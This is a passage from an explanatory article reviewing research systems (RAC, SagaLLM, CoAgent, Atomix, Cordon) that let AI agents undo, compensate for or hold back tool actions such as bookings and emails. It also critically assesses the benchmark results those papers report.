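- **Replay:** The system repeats everything that users and incoming mail did after the saved state, this time on the repaired server.

Replay was possible because a separate program between the server and its users recorded each request before the server handled it. It recorded what the user had asked for, such as deleting a particular message, rather than what the server did in response. If the server had handled a request wrongly, the system could therefore repeat the request without repeating the error.

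The difficult part was that users had already seen the old results, and the corrected filter might make a message someone had read disappear. After replaying each request, the system compared the new output with a record of what the user had originally seen. If a message or folder had changed or gone missing, it usually put a note in the user's mailbox that apologised, described the change and explained why it was necessary. It ignored newly appeared messages because the sorting in users' email programs typically hides such differences.

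Users might also have acted on what they saw. Suppose someone deleted a message after reading it, and the repair then changed its contents. The user might have wanted to keep the new version, so the system could cancel the deletion, tell the user and leave the decision to them. It also didn't retry requests whose failure the user had already seen, because a person who failed to create a folder under one name had probably created it under another and didn't need both.

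For incoming mail, the system used gating, which meant delaying the final rejection of a message it failed to deliver, typically for four hours. The sender immediately received a notice that the server would keep trying, and if the administrator fixed the server within that time, the message went through. Once the system had sent the final rejection, it would not deliver the message during replay, because the sender might already have acted on the rejection.

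Brown and Patterson tested the system with a simulated load of 10,000 users. The system added about half a second to a typical mail-reading session, and a 120-gigabyte disk could hold about three weeks of records. Restoring the saved state took just under 10 minutes. Replay ran about 1.3 times as fast as the original activity at peak load, so repeating half an hour of mail would take about 23 minutes. Replay at that speed was feasible for a serious fault, but the researchers found it disappointing.

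Those tests measured computers, and Brown and Patterson didn't test in 2003 whether users would accept the changes. They expected users to do so if the system explained the changes well enough, and pointed out that people already accepted notes from virus filters in place of suspicious messages. Brown, Chung and colleagues (2004) evaluated the undo tool with human participants and found that it made the service more dependable, but that some of its behaviour needed improvement.

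The system also worked only on mail inside a server that the administrator controlled. Brown and Patterson said they did not intend to tackle "unsending" email on the internet.

### Why compensation worked for these businesses

Engineers could plan for failures because they knew the steps beforehand. In Temporal's example, a developer has listed all four steps before the first customer opens an account. The developer can work out what will exist if the third step fails, test that case, and decide that an empty account is harmless. Coffee shop staff likewise know how to handle each mistake because the same few happen often.

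This also let people who understood the business write the compensating actions in advance. Cancelling an order may involve returning money, releasing stock and stopping a delivery, and a general-purpose engine cannot infer those steps from the order itself. Even with these steps written out, the teams that Laigner and colleagues surveyed struggled with inconsistent data.

Finally, the other party had to accept the cancellation. If a guest cancels early, a hotel can sell the room to someone else, and if it can't, a cancellation fee can cover some of the loss. Companies that deal with each other regularly can agree on these terms beforehand and build them into their systems. A coffee shop has little use for a returned drink, but it can afford to throw it away to keep a customer.

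An AI agent may choose its steps only after it receives a request, and may combine services whose owners have never agreed on how to cancel anything. A developer who doesn't know that the agent will book a hotel can't write a compensating action for that booking, but can write one for the booking tool in general, if the hotel offers a way to cancel, or leave the agent to work out what to do after something goes wrong.

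## How agent frameworks carry out compensation

An agent that arranges a trip chooses its steps as it goes, so it may start with the flight or the hotel, try three car rental firms, or email the travellers halfway through. Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, describe a common design, ReAct, in which a language model picks an action, reads the result and picks the next. They consider it untenable to ask developers to write recovery code for such an agent, because the developers would have to foresee every path it might take.

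An agent with 10 tools that makes five calls could make them in 100,000 different sequences. But if each tool has one compensating action, the developer needs only 10 compensating actions. Several recent systems therefore attach a compensating action to each tool and use a record of what the agent did to work out the order in which to run them.

A simpler approach is to instruct the model to clean up after a failure. The model must then track what it booked, find the right cancellation tools and call them in a sensible order. Perera and colleagues consider this unreliable in complicated cases, because every failure and retry adds to the text the model must work from.

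Researchers studied the problem long before language models could use tools. According to Perera and colleagues, Unruh and others argued in 2005 that many systems of cooperating agents could not return to a fully consistent state and should aim for an acceptable one. Their agents retried and compensated, and if that failed, they passed the problem along the chain of agents that had called one another. Developers still had to write most of the recovery logic. According to *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the 2024 proposal for GoEX, a system for running applications built on language models, argued that such systems should offer undo.

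### Listing the steps beforehand

A framework can deal with unpredictable steps by settling them before the agent acts. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) does this by separating planning from booking. In its example, a user wants to fly from San Francisco to Berlin, go on to Cologne and fly home for at most $5,000. A language model drafts several itineraries and revises them until the user chooses one. The system then turns that itinerary into a saga of five bookings: the outbound flight, the Berlin hotel, the train, the Cologne hotel and the flight home. The compensating action for each booking is to cancel it.

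If the Cologne hotel is full, the basic saga rule cancels the train, the Berlin hotel and the outbound flight, in that order. Chang and Geng also describe a system that can replan only the affected part of the trip, because it keeps a graph of which bookings depend on which. It reports the error to the planning model, and the user approves the revised plan before the system books anything else.

The user therefore makes one decision about the whole trip instead of five. This is a compromise between approving every action and approving none, and it works best if the plan shows what cancelling each booking would cost. SagaLLM records cancellation policies, deadlines and confirmation numbers outside the language model. Models can lose track of details in a long conversation, and the software may be unable to cancel a booking without its confirmation number.

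Chang and Geng write that a failed sequence leads to a "coherently compensated return to the original state". Their own example doesn't fully restore that state, because it cancels flights "with applicable fees" and hotels according to the hotel's policy, so the traveller loses some money.

Perera and colleagues point out that SagaLLM still relies on a language model to write the code for carrying out the plan, choose the compensating actions and find the details to pass to them. When something unexpected happens, the system has to plan again, which takes time and may set off more cancellations.

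In Microsoft's agent governance toolkit, the developer lists the steps instead. Microsoft's *Tutorial 11 — Saga Orchestration* shows how to give each step one address for carrying it out and another for undoing it. In the tutorial's example, agents propose a code change, test it and try to install it on a trial system. The installation fails, so the toolkit cancels the test run and withdraws the proposed change. A developer could pair booking a hotel with cancelling it in the same way.

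This makes the compensating actions predictable, but the developer has to watch for timeouts. The toolkit marks a step as failed if it takes too long, and it compensates only for steps it has marked as successful. If the hotel books the room but replies too late, the toolkit leaves the room booked. Temporal's advice to register the compensating action before the step starts would help with unknown outcomes like this one.

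The other problem is that the toolkit counts a compensation as successful if the developer's code finishes without an error. The code in the tutorial's first example only prints a message, and the toolkit still marks the saga as completed. In a real application, the code would have to check with the hotel that the booking has been cancelled.

### Working backwards from a log

Perera and colleagues, who work at the software company WSO2 and the University of Stuttgart, built RAC for agents that choose their steps as they go. It sits between the agent and its tools, and developers can add it without rewriting the agent. In the invented trip from earlier, where the agent books a flight and a hotel, emails the travellers and then can't find a car, RAC would work as follows:

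1. RAC records each tool call in a log before the call starts and adds the result when it finishes. By the time the agent looks for a car, the log contains the flight, the hotel and the email.
2. When the car rental fails, RAC uses the error code or a language model to decide whether the problem is temporary. If it is, RAC waits and tries again.
3. If retrying doesn't help, RAC asks a language model for an alternative, such as another rental firm.
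4. If that fails too, RAC works out from the log what the agent has done and runs the compensating actions in reverse order.
5. RAC gives the agent a report of what happened, and the agent decides what to do next.

The report helps the agent avoid acting as if the cancelled steps were still in effect. In an example from Perera and colleagues, three agents edit a reservation. The first finds the account, the second changes the flight and hotel, and the third charges a fee for the change. If the hotel change fails permanently, RAC restores the original flight, and the third agent can see from the report that it shouldn't charge the fee.

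To cancel the flight, RAC needs to know which tool cancels flights and which details to send it, such as the confirmation number. It can get this information from three sources:

- The agent's developer can put it in the agent's settings.
- The tool's owner can add a field to the tool's MCP description that names another tool on the same server as its compensating action.
- If neither has done so, a language model looks for a suitable tool and works out which earlier result contains the details.

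The paper orders the first two sources one way in its overview and the opposite way later, so it is unclear which takes precedence if the developer and the tool's owner disagree.

Perera and colleagues call RAC deterministic. Its log and reverse ordering are, but a language model may still decide whether to retry, which alternative to try, which tool compensates for a step and what details to send. In most of their tests, a model chose the compensating actions. If the model picks the wrong confirmation number, RAC will cancel the wrong booking.

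When RAC finds no compensating action for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects. Perera and colleagues chose this because many harmless tools, such as one that prints text on a screen, have no opposite, and stopping with an error each time would make the agent useless. But in the invented trip, the email tool may have no opposite either. Unless the model uses it again to send a correction, RAC will cancel the hotel and the flight and report success, while the travellers still have an itinerary for a cancelled trip.

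Microsoft's toolkit does the opposite, counting a step without an undo address as a failed compensation and passing the saga to a person. This is safer for a step that sent an email, but it also alerts a person to a step that only looked up fares. Microsoft repeats the usual advice to put steps such as emails last, but an agent that chooses its own steps may not follow it. Someone has to specify which tools change anything so that the software can tell a fare search from a sent email.

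RAC's current version also undoes everything the agent has done, even if the traveller would be happy to keep the flight and hotel and take a train instead of a car. Perera and colleagues leave partial compensation to future work. Their published algorithm stops and reports an error as soon as a compensating action fails. If the hotel refused to cancel, RAC would never reach the flight, and the traveller would have to cancel the flight without RAC to get the 400 euros back. An engineer could fix this by letting the algorithm continue with any remaining steps that don't depend on the failed one.

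### Saving what the undo will need

RAC looks up a compensating action when it needs one, which can be too late. Suppose an agent moves a hotel booking from 3 May to 10 May, using a tool that replies only "updated". To move the booking back, the software needs the old date, but the log may contain only the new one.

Lyu and colleagues, at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, designed CoAgent to avoid this. Each tool that changes something has three stages:

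| Stage | Moving a hotel booking | Deleting a database |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prepare | Save the old dates | Save a copy of the database's structure and contents |
| Execute | Change the dates | Delete the database |
| Reverse | Put the old dates back | Rebuild the database from the copy |

If no suitable tool exists, the agent can ask a second agent, the ToolSmith, to write one. The ToolSmith can inspect the system but may not change it. In RAC, a language model may have to pick a compensating action from the existing tools after a failure, whereas the ToolSmith uses a language model to write the compensating action before the step runs. That leaves time to save the information needed to undo the step, and a developer could also test the new tool on a harmless booking.

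Unlike the other systems, CoAgent uses these compensating actions to coordinate several agents that work on the same thing at once. It tries to produce the result they would have reached by working one after another, in an order it assigns at the start. Suppose a group has two hotel rooms. The first agent has to set the number to three, and the second has to add one for a late arrival, so the group should end up with four. If the second agent acts first, the number goes from two to three, and the first agent's change then leaves it at three. CoAgent would instead undo the addition, set the number to three, and then let the second agent add its room.

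Restoring a saved value is safe only if nobody else has changed it in the meantime. CoAgent tracks changes that agents make through its own tools, and the proof that it produces the right order assumes that all changes to the shared system go through those tools. If a traveller phones the hotel to add a room, CoAgent won't record the change, and a later undo could remove the room.

Lyu and colleagues accept that some actions, such as external email and payments, have no reverse stage. CoAgent blocks these actions until every agent earlier in the order has finished. This prevents an agent from paying based on information that an earlier agent is about to change. But an agent working alone has no earlier agents to wait for and can pay immediately, so the rule doesn't stop it from making a payment for the wrong week.

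### Holding back what can't be undone

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) combines compensation with gating. The system sorts the effects of tool calls by whether it can undo them and whether it can postpone them. The paper's example is a holiday much like the invented trip.

| Kind of effect | Example | While the agent works | If the trip succeeds | If the trip fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
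| Reversible, sometimes at a cost | Flight or hotel booking | Book immediately | Keep the booking | Cancel it |
| Bufferable | Itinerary file on the agent's own computer | Keep the change aside | Save the file | Discard the change |
| Irreversible | Email to the travellers | Hold the email and tell the agent it is in the queue | Send it | Discard it |

Atomix would have kept the email in the invented trip in the queue and discarded it when the car rental failed. The travellers would not have received the wrong itinerary, even though the agent tried to send it too early. The hotel's 50-euro fee would remain, and Atomix would report it as unresolved instead of describing the undo as clean.

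Atomix holds the email until the agent has finished this part of its work. The software directing the agent signals this by "sealing" the group of actions, after which the agent can't add to it. Atomix also waits until no earlier work on the same bookings can still arrive. If another agent has changed a reservation in the meantime, Atomix abandons the group to avoid sending a confirmation based on old information.

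Atomix can easily hold back an email because the agent rarely needs a reply before it continues. A non-refundable hotel room is harder to handle because Atomix can't get the money back once it books the room. If it holds the request instead, the agent has no confirmation, and the room may be gone by the time Atomix sends the request. An agent that needs two such bookings could still end up with only one, and Mohammadi and colleagues say that software outside the sellers' systems can't prevent this.

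Atomix also depends on someone labelling each effect correctly. An adapter, a short piece of code around each tool, supplies the label, the compensating action and an idempotency key. If a developer mislabels email as reversible, Atomix sends it immediately and no later step can recall it. One label may not be enough for a tool whose effects vary, such as a hotel booking tool that sells some rooms with free cancellation and others without it.

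*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) holds back more of the agent's actions. It makes file changes in a separate copy and puts every message or request to an outside service in an outbox. When the agent has finished, Cordon checks the whole task and then either releases everything or discards it.

Checking the whole task can reveal problems that checking each step separately would miss. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, an agent investigates a computer failure by reading logs, summarising them and messaging colleagues on Slack. Each step is reasonable, but the logs contain a secret key that could end up in the message. Cordon records which results the agent used to produce each output, so it can stop the message even if the summary no longer contains the key in its original form.

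Holding outgoing requests until the end works well when most of the task happens on files and the agent only has to send a message at the end. It suits trip booking less well. Cordon would let the agent search for fares, but it would keep the flight, hotel and car requests in the outbox until the end. The agent couldn't stop in response to a failed car rental, because the car request would not have been sent yet. When Cordon released the requests, the flight booking might succeed and the car rental fail, and someone would have to cancel the flight. Cordon keeps the records needed for this, but Chen and colleagues do not claim that it can undo requests it has already sent.

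If Cordon crashes after sending a request, such as a hotel booking, it resends the request only if it has evidence that the first attempt did not go through. In some cases, it prompts for a manual review. This is slower than RAC's automatic retry but less likely to book the traveller two rooms.

### Who supplies the compensating action

All of these systems need a person or a model to decide which action undoes which. They differ in where they get this knowledge, and some accept it from more than one source.

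| Supplier | Where this happens | What could go wrong with a hotel booking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent's developer | Microsoft's toolkit, RAC's settings, Atomix's adapters | The hotel changes its cancellation process, and the developer's code no longer works |
| The tool's owner | RAC's extra field in the MCP description | The hotel names a cancellation tool but not the fee or the deadline |
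| A language model | SagaLLM, RAC when it has no other source, CoAgent's ToolSmith | The model picks the wrong tool or cancels the wrong reservation |

A developer can test compensating actions before customers rely on them, and can choose ones that suit the agent's purpose. A business travel agency might want to offer another hotel before cancelling anything, while a concert organiser might cancel the whole trip if the flight is unavailable. But MCP lets an agent discover tools while it is running, so it may use one that the developer didn't know about and couldn't prepare for.

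The tool's owner knows best how its booking system works and has to write the description only once for every agent that uses it. But the owner's interests may differ from the traveller's. A hotel earns more from guests who don't cancel, so it has little reason to make cancellation easy for software to find. RAC's field also names only a tool on the same server, so it can't cover cases where a customer books through one company but has to cancel through another.

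A language model can suggest a compensating action for almost any tool, even if neither the developer nor the tool's owner has specified how to undo it. But the model has to rely on tool names and descriptions, which can mislead. Suppose a hotel offers one tool called "release_room" that frees the room but keeps the payment, and another called "refund_booking" that frees the room and returns the payment. If the model picks "release_room" to cancel a 300-euro booking, the traveller loses the money.

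It is therefore safer to use the model before the trip than in the middle of a failure. The model could propose a compensating action for each tool in the agent's catalogue, and the developer could try these actions on test bookings and correct the bad ones. The agent would need the model to improvise a compensating action only for a tool it had just discovered. For an expensive booking with such a tool, the software could ask the traveller first.

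The software should check the result of a compensating action, whoever supplies that action. SagaLLM's design includes a check that compensation has left the bookings consistent. For a hotel, the software could look up the reservation after cancelling it and compare the refund with the expected amount, because a reply of "success" may mean only that the hotel has received the cancellation request.

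### The trigger problem

A saga starts compensating when a step fails, but an agent's mistaken action usually completes without an error. If the agent booked the whole trip for the wrong week, RAC's log would contain four completed calls and no error, so nothing would trigger a cancellation.

Lyu and colleagues observed a similar problem when they ran two agents on a live group of computers. One agent had to repair several services that were running a faulty version of their software. The other had to make a trial copy of one of those services, and it looked up the version before the first agent had repaired that service. Both agents reported success, but the copy still had the faulty version. The repairing agent saw the copy in its final check but decided it was not part of its job.

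CoAgent can catch this mistake because it tracks what each agent has read and changed. When the first agent repaired the service, CoAgent notified the second agent that its information was out of date, and the second agent corrected the copy. But CoAgent looks only for conflicts of this kind, so it would not catch a single agent that reads the right calendar and picks the wrong week.

Several of the other systems let developers add a check for actions that succeed but are wrong. RAC can examine each completed call with a prompt written by the user. Atomix can run a developer's test before it makes the results final, though Mohammadi and colleagues leave the content of that test to others. SagaLLM uses separate language-model agents to check prices, schedules and budgets, and starts compensation if they find a serious problem. Chang and Geng saw a need for this when a model's revised plan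 for a Thanksgiving dinner left a turkey in the oven with nobody home, which the model had been told not to do.

Cordon's checks concern security more than the traveller's wishes. They detect secrets leaving the system, actions beyond the agent's authority and missing approvals. A trip in the wrong week would pass them unless someone had limited the agent's authority to particular dates. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, Tallam (2026) also proposes letting a policy system order a rollback, so that either a failed step or a rule violation could trigger one.

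All of these checks need a statement of what the traveller wanted. If the traveller typed the dates into a form, ordinary code can compare them with the hotel's confirmation without a language model. Checking is harder if the traveller wrote "the week after the conference" and the agent looked up the wrong conference. A checker that compares the bookings with the agent's own notes will find no discrepancy. To catch the error, it would have to start again from the original message, and it might make the same mistake.

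A checker can also raise false alarms, and acting on them does harm. Suppose 1,000 trips complete without an error, but 20 are for the wrong dates. A checker catches 80% of the wrong trips and flags 2% of the correct ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong dates (20 trips) | 16 | 4 |
| Right dates (980 trips) | about 20 | about 960 |

If the software cancelled every flagged trip automatically, it would cancel more good trips than bad ones. At the hotel fee from the invented trip, cancelling the good ones alone would cost about 1,000 euros, and some travellers might not be able to rebook their flights at the same price. Perera and colleagues saw a mild version of this problem in their modified copy of SagaLLM, where the checking agent sometimes triggered replanning and unnecessary compensation.

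Showing the flagged trips to the travellers would be better. About 36 travellers would have to recheck their bookings, instead of all 1,000 approving them beforehand, but four wrong trips would still get through. This is a good trade if those four travellers would lose very little, which might be the case with free cancellation and a reminder a week before departure. If the tickets are non-refundable, asking everyone to confirm the dates before paying could easily be worth the trouble.

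The check also has to happen before the task is complete, because many of these systems can't undo it automatically after that. CoAgent deletes the information it saved for its reverse stage, Atomix treats the bookings as final, and Microsoft's toolkit doesn't allow a completed saga to start compensating. If the traveller notices the wrong week the next morning, the software will no longer cancel the hotel automatically, even though the hotel may still be willing to cancel.

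A developer could keep the confirmation numbers and compensating actions until the sellers' last cancellation deadline, and include a button in the traveller's confirmation email, next to the dates, that runs those actions. Most travellers look at that email anyway, and they know better than any checker which week they meant.

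## Experiments on agents that undo their own steps

In experiments so far, agents have usually left fewer stray bookings and messages behind when separate software handled recovery than when the language model had to clean up by itself. The systems' own designers ran nearly all of these experiments. The evidence is strongest for holding an email back until the task has succeeded, which avoids having to undo it. There is little evidence on the hardest case, where the software has to cancel several finished steps.

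### Finishing the job or handing it over

τ²-bench is a set of simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. For their 2026 paper on RAC, Perera and colleagues used the tasks in which something goes wrong and could leave an unwanted change behind. They compared four methods: a plain agent, the same agent with written instructions and examples for recovering from failures, SagaLLM, and RAC. All four used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model, and each task ran three times.

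| Method | Airline | Shop | Telephone company |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain agent | 82% | 90% | 45% |
| Agent with recovery instructions | 82% | 91% | No result |
| SagaLLM | 97% | 98% | 100% |
| RAC | 97% | 100% | 99% |

Telling the model how to recover made almost no difference, while both systems with their own recovery software did clearly better. But an agent can succeed on this benchmark without doing what the customer asked. An agent that can't handle a request is instructed to pass the customer to a human, and this counts as a success if the agent leaves no side effects.

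For the telephone company, the benchmark also measures how often the agent finished the job. RAC did so in 99% of runs, SagaLLM in 2% and the plain agent in 1%, so SagaLLM got its perfect score almost entirely by handing tasks over to staff. That might satisfy a company that mainly wants to avoid a mess, but its staff would still have to do nearly all of the work. According to RAC's own logs, it finished 81% of the airline tasks and 89% of the shop tasks, but there are no comparable figures for the other methods.

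RAC was also faster than SagaLLM on the shop tasks, taking 22 seconds against 65. Perera and colleagues write that it was faster on the telephone tasks too, but by their own figures it was slower, taking 58 seconds against 32. RAC also used 176,000 tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, against SagaLLM's 100,000. It probably needed more time and tokens because finishing the work takes more effort than handing it over.

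### Failures the task description left out

The second set of tests used REALM-Bench, a collection of planning problems by Chang and Geng, who also designed SagaLLM. The problems describe in advance what may go wrong, so a model can plan for it. On the five problems that Perera and colleagues chose, the plain agent succeeded in every run with Gemini, so RAC could not improve the success rate.

They then added three tasks with failures that the description didn't mention. In the first, the agent schedules jobs on machines that break down temporarily, and it can succeed by trying again. In the second, the breakdowns are permanent, so the agent has to give up without leaving anything behind. In the third, the agent books flights for three people one after another. The third booking always fails, so the agent must cancel the first two.

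They later repeated these tasks with GPT-5.4, a stronger model from OpenAI. Each cell below gives the number of successes in three runs, first with Gemini and then with GPT-5.4.

| Task | Plain agent | With recovery instructions | SagaLLM | RAC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Temporary breakdowns | 0, 0 | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |
| Permanent breakdowns | 0, 3 | 0, 3 | 2, 0 | 3, 3 |
| Group booking | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 2, 0 |

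RAC did best overall with Gemini. Only the group booking really tests undoing, because RAC could solve the first task by retrying and succeeded in the second without running any compensating actions. The comparison of how well these methods cancel finished bookings after a surprise therefore rests on three runs of one task per method. Two successes in three runs are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between 9% and 99%.

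RAC also recorded 15 compensating actions on the group booking, where two would have been enough. Even if that is the total for all three runs, the average is five per run. This is possibly because RAC hands control back to the agent after undoing its work, and the agent may then book the same flights again. In a simulation this only takes extra time, but real cancellations can carry fees.

SagaLLM ran far more unnecessary compensating actions when its limits were removed. Perera and colleagues normally allowed it three rounds of planning and a million tokens per task. Without those limits, on the task with permanent breakdowns, it replanned ten times, used 5 million tokens and ran 34,000 unnecessary compensating actions before giving up. At the 50-euro hotel fee from the invented trip, that many cancellations would cost 1.7 million euros. A developer should probably limit how many compensating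 actions an agent can run for one task, and have it ask a person when it reaches the limit.

The results with GPT-5.4 are less favourable to RAC. No method completed the group booking, and the agent with recovery instructions matched RAC on all three added tasks. RAC did slightly better on two of the original planning problems, with three successes in three runs against two. Perera and colleagues attribute the stronger model's failures to hallucination, in which a model makes things up, but say firm conclusions would need more results. To save money, they used GPT-5.4 only for problems on which some method had already failed.

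Another weakness of the comparison with SagaLLM is that some of SagaLLM's failures may come from repairs to its code. The published code didn't run properly, and Chang and Geng didn't answer a request for help, so Perera and colleagues repaired it by following the SagaLLM papers. They published their repaired copy so that others can check it.

The paper also gives two different sets of results for one of the original problems, planning a Thanksgiving dinner. In one table, RAC and SagaLLM both succeed in all three runs with Gemini. In another, RAC succeeds once and SagaLLM twice with the same model. The text describes this problem as an exception to RAC's success, which fits the second table.

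Perera and colleagues repeated some tasks with compensating actions specified by hand instead of chosen by a language model, and RAC succeeded just as often. They didn't report doing this for the group booking, so it is unclear whether RAC's failed run there came from choosing the wrong cancellation or from something else.

### Tool calls that fail at random

Mohammadi and colleagues tested Atomix on shop tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, using OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Their software gave every tool call a fixed chance of going wrong. Some calls failed before they had any effect, while others took effect and then returned an error, so the agent could not tell whether they had worked. The software could also deliver a request twice, make it time out, or cause a compensating action to fail.

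A run counted as a clean success only if the agent completed the task and left no duplicates, residue or unresolved compensation. The main comparison used 30 tasks at each fault rate and 10 for the version without faults.

| Method | No faults | 10% of calls fail | 30% of calls fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Atomix | 60% | 73% | 57% |
| Checkpoint replay | 60% | 63% | 53% |
| Try-confirm-cancel | 60% | 40% | 3% |
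| Saga compensation | 60% | 37% | 7% |
| No protection | 50% | 27% | 0% |

Three other methods, which mostly relied on locks or checks for outdated information, also reached only 3% to 7% at the highest fault rate. Under try-confirm-cancel, each service first reserves something, then confirms or releases it later. Checkpoint replay, which restores the agent's saved state and runs the steps again, had 16 clean successes out of 30, against 17 for Atomix. In a larger comparison at the 10% fault rate, Atomix succeeded in 67 of 114 runs and checkpoint replay in 61, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

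A 30% fault rate is very high. An agent that makes ten calls would avoid a fault only about 3% of the time, so a method with weak recovery has almost no chance of success. Mohammadi and colleagues chose the rate to stress the systems and don't present it as typical of real services. Even when every tool worked, the agent failed about four tasks in ten, and undoing failed tool calls can't prevent those failures.

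It isn't clear why saga compensation did so badly. When Mohammadi and colleagues tested the faults separately on τ-bench, lost replies seemed to be the problem, since the saga version succeeded in 43% of runs with lost replies and 70% of runs with duplicated requests. In a simplified simulation, it did better with lost replies (100%) than with duplicates (60%). Atomix scored 100% on both in the simulation, partly because it uses idempotency keys, which engineers can also add to an ordinary saga. The saga version was a reconstruction for these tests, so its 7% does not measure the performance of Temporal or any other commercial product.

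Random, independent faults also differ from a typical outage, in which a service fails for a while and then recovers. Mohammadi and colleagues approximated an outage by making calls fail in groups of three, at an overall rate of about 12%. Atomix succeeded in 67% of runs, the unprotected agent in 60% and saga compensation in 43%. With 30 runs per method, none of these differences is reliable. But Atomix's lead over the unprotected agent was only 7 percentage points, compared with 46 when calls failed independently at a similar rate. Grouped faults interrupt a task fewer times, so an unprotected agent has a better chance of finishing.

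In further tests, GPT-5 used copies of websites and Claude Sonnet 4 operated a desktop computer. With 30% of calls failing, Atomix succeeded in 57% of the website runs and 37% of the desktop runs. Checkpoint replay again did as well or slightly worse, while saga compensation succeeded in only 10% and 4%. The tests used only 10 website tasks and 7 desktop tasks, so the general pattern is more reliable than the exact figures.

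### Emails that should not go out

Checkpoint replay and Atomix differed much more when a task included an email. Mohammadi and colleagues connected the agents to a real mail and message receiver and made them abandon tasks for five reasons:

- a tool failed;
- the agent had explored several plans and chosen a different one;
- information the agent had relied on was out of date;
- a final check rejected the result;
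- the task timed out.

Each of the five reasons came up 100 times, giving 500 emails that should not be sent. Another 500 runs contained emails that should be sent, because otherwise a system could get a perfect score by sending nothing. Every method delivered all 500 of these.

| Method | Invalid emails sent, out of 500 |
| --- | --- |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Try-confirm-cancel | 0 |
| Checkpoint replay | 200 |
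| Saga compensation | 400 |
| No protection | 500 |
| Atomix with email labelled incorrectly | 300 |

The saga version sent each email as soon as the agent requested it, and no compensating action could unsend it. Checkpoint replay sent invalid emails after tool failures and timeouts because it ran the calls again. Atomix held all invalid emails in its queue when its label for the email tool was correct, but sent 60% of them when the label was wrong.

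For each reason for abandoning a task, a method sent either all 100 invalid emails or none. The 500 trials are therefore closer to five test cases repeated many times than to 500 independent ones. They are good evidence that the queue works as designed, but not evidence of how it would handle other reasons.

Try-confirm-cancel held emails back as well as Atomix did once the researchers had written code for the email tool, and so did a method based on locks and a log. Much of the benefit therefore comes from gating itself, which developers can add in several ways. Atomix took less programming, with about 17 lines of code per tool, compared with about 50 for try-confirm-cancel and about 30 for the method based on locks and a log.

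Chen and colleagues found a similar advantage when they tested Cordon, which holds back outgoing messages and checks the whole task before releasing them. They used 45 workflows in which an agent could break a rule, for example by leaking a secret. Without protection, the agent broke a rule in all 45. Methods based on existing defences stopped 14 violations before they took effect, and Cordon stopped all 45.

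Cordon also cut average task time by 25% to 28% compared with an unprotected agent, but this figure excludes time spent waiting for people to approve actions. That waiting is one of the main reasons to prefer undoing actions to requiring approval for them, so the comparison can't show whether Cordon makes the whole process faster.

When Chen and colleagues abandoned tasks in five fixed scenarios, Cordon typically rolled back the changes in about 4 milliseconds, and work could resume afterwards in all 15 checks. Those changes were in a separate copy that Cordon controlled, so it could simply discard them. Cancelling a hotel booking would take much longer and might not work.

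### Keeping track of what has happened

To undo a step, an agent or its software needs a record that the step took place. Chang and Geng gave planning problems to four language models in March 2025 and found that some lost track of which steps had been completed. In one problem, Pat has to collect two friends from an airport and get them to a wedding by 3 p.m. At 1 p.m., after Pat has picked up his friends and left, an accident triples travel times to and from the airport.

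DeepSeek R1 responded with a new plan in which Pat had not yet left the wedding venue. If Pat had been an agent with a confirmed booking, a model making the same mistake might have planned as if there were nothing to cancel. SagaLLM avoids this by planning from its saved record of completed actions.

A problem this small may not always need a record. OpenAI's o1 model kept track of the 10 minutes the friends had been driving and the 30 minutes they had left. It tripled the remaining time to 90 minutes and had them arrive at 2:30, in time for the photos. SagaLLM's formula gives the same answer. Chang and Geng criticise o1 for not checking whether the car had already passed the accident, but its plan was feasible.

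The SagaLLM paper presents these results as worked schedules, without success rates or trial counts. Compensation in these problems meant removing an item from a timetable, and nobody had bought or booked anything. The experiment is therefore better evidence that models can lose track of events than that SagaLLM can undo real actions.

Lyu and colleagues tested what happens when two agents change the same things at the same time. They built ten pairs of conflicting tasks, half in a simulated office and half on a live group of computers, and ran each pair ten times with the DeepSeek v4 flash model. They counted a run as correct if the result matched what the agents would have produced working one after the other.

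Agents without coordination got this right in 13% of runs. CoAgent came within about 5 percentage points of agents working in turn and finished 1.4 times as fast. In five of the 100 runs, CoAgent notified an agent of a relevant change, but the agent wrongly treated it as irrelevant to its task.

Locks kept the results mostly correct but hardly saved any time. Agents tend to read a lot of data at the start of a task and keep it locked while the model reasons, so the two agents deadlocked an average of 0.81 times per run, each waiting for the other. Each time, the software had to undo one agent's work and restart it. Gray's objection to holding locks during long transactions also applies to agents.

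CoAgent was faster partly because agents could repair only what had become wrong. In the earlier example, where one agent copied a service that still had a faulty version of its software, that agent corrected a single setting. It finished the repair 6.4 seconds after the other agent's change, whereas discarding the work and starting again took about 29 seconds. Similarly, a traveller could replace the unavailable car and keep the flight and hotel.

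In a separate test of 71 computer-maintenance tasks, an agent using CoAgent completed 63, while an agent typing its own commands completed 45. CoAgent had built 12 tools that made changes, each with a working way to undo those changes. But the reversals don't explain the higher score. Lyu and colleagues found that seeing the list of tools helped. For example, a tool for comparing network ports gave the agent the idea that the ports might be the problem.

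### When the agent itself is wrong

In these experiments, the researchers mostly supplied compensating actions that worked. In Perera and colleagues' tests, every method had access to the same cancellation tools. An agent booking real trips would also encounter hotels that offer no cancellation tool, charge a fee or refuse a refund.

In one Atomix test, Mohammadi and colleagues gave compensating actions a 30% chance of failing and ran 600 trials. Something remained unresolved in 43 trials, and Atomix correctly identified all of them. With this reporting switched off, 36 of another 600 trials looked clean when they weren't. Accurate reports let a person phone the hotel or request a refund, but the test can't show how often anyone would have to, since the researchers chose the failure rate.

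Measuring that would take many attempts with real sellers. To be 95% confident that a hotel's cancellation process works at least 99% of the time, a researcher would need about 300 successful cancellations in a row. None of these experiments tried this with real businesses.

Nobody outside the experiments reacted to the agents' actions, either. The receiver in the email test recorded each message, but no traveller read one and changed their plans. The tests can therefore show how many emails got out, but not whether a correction would have fixed any problems they caused.

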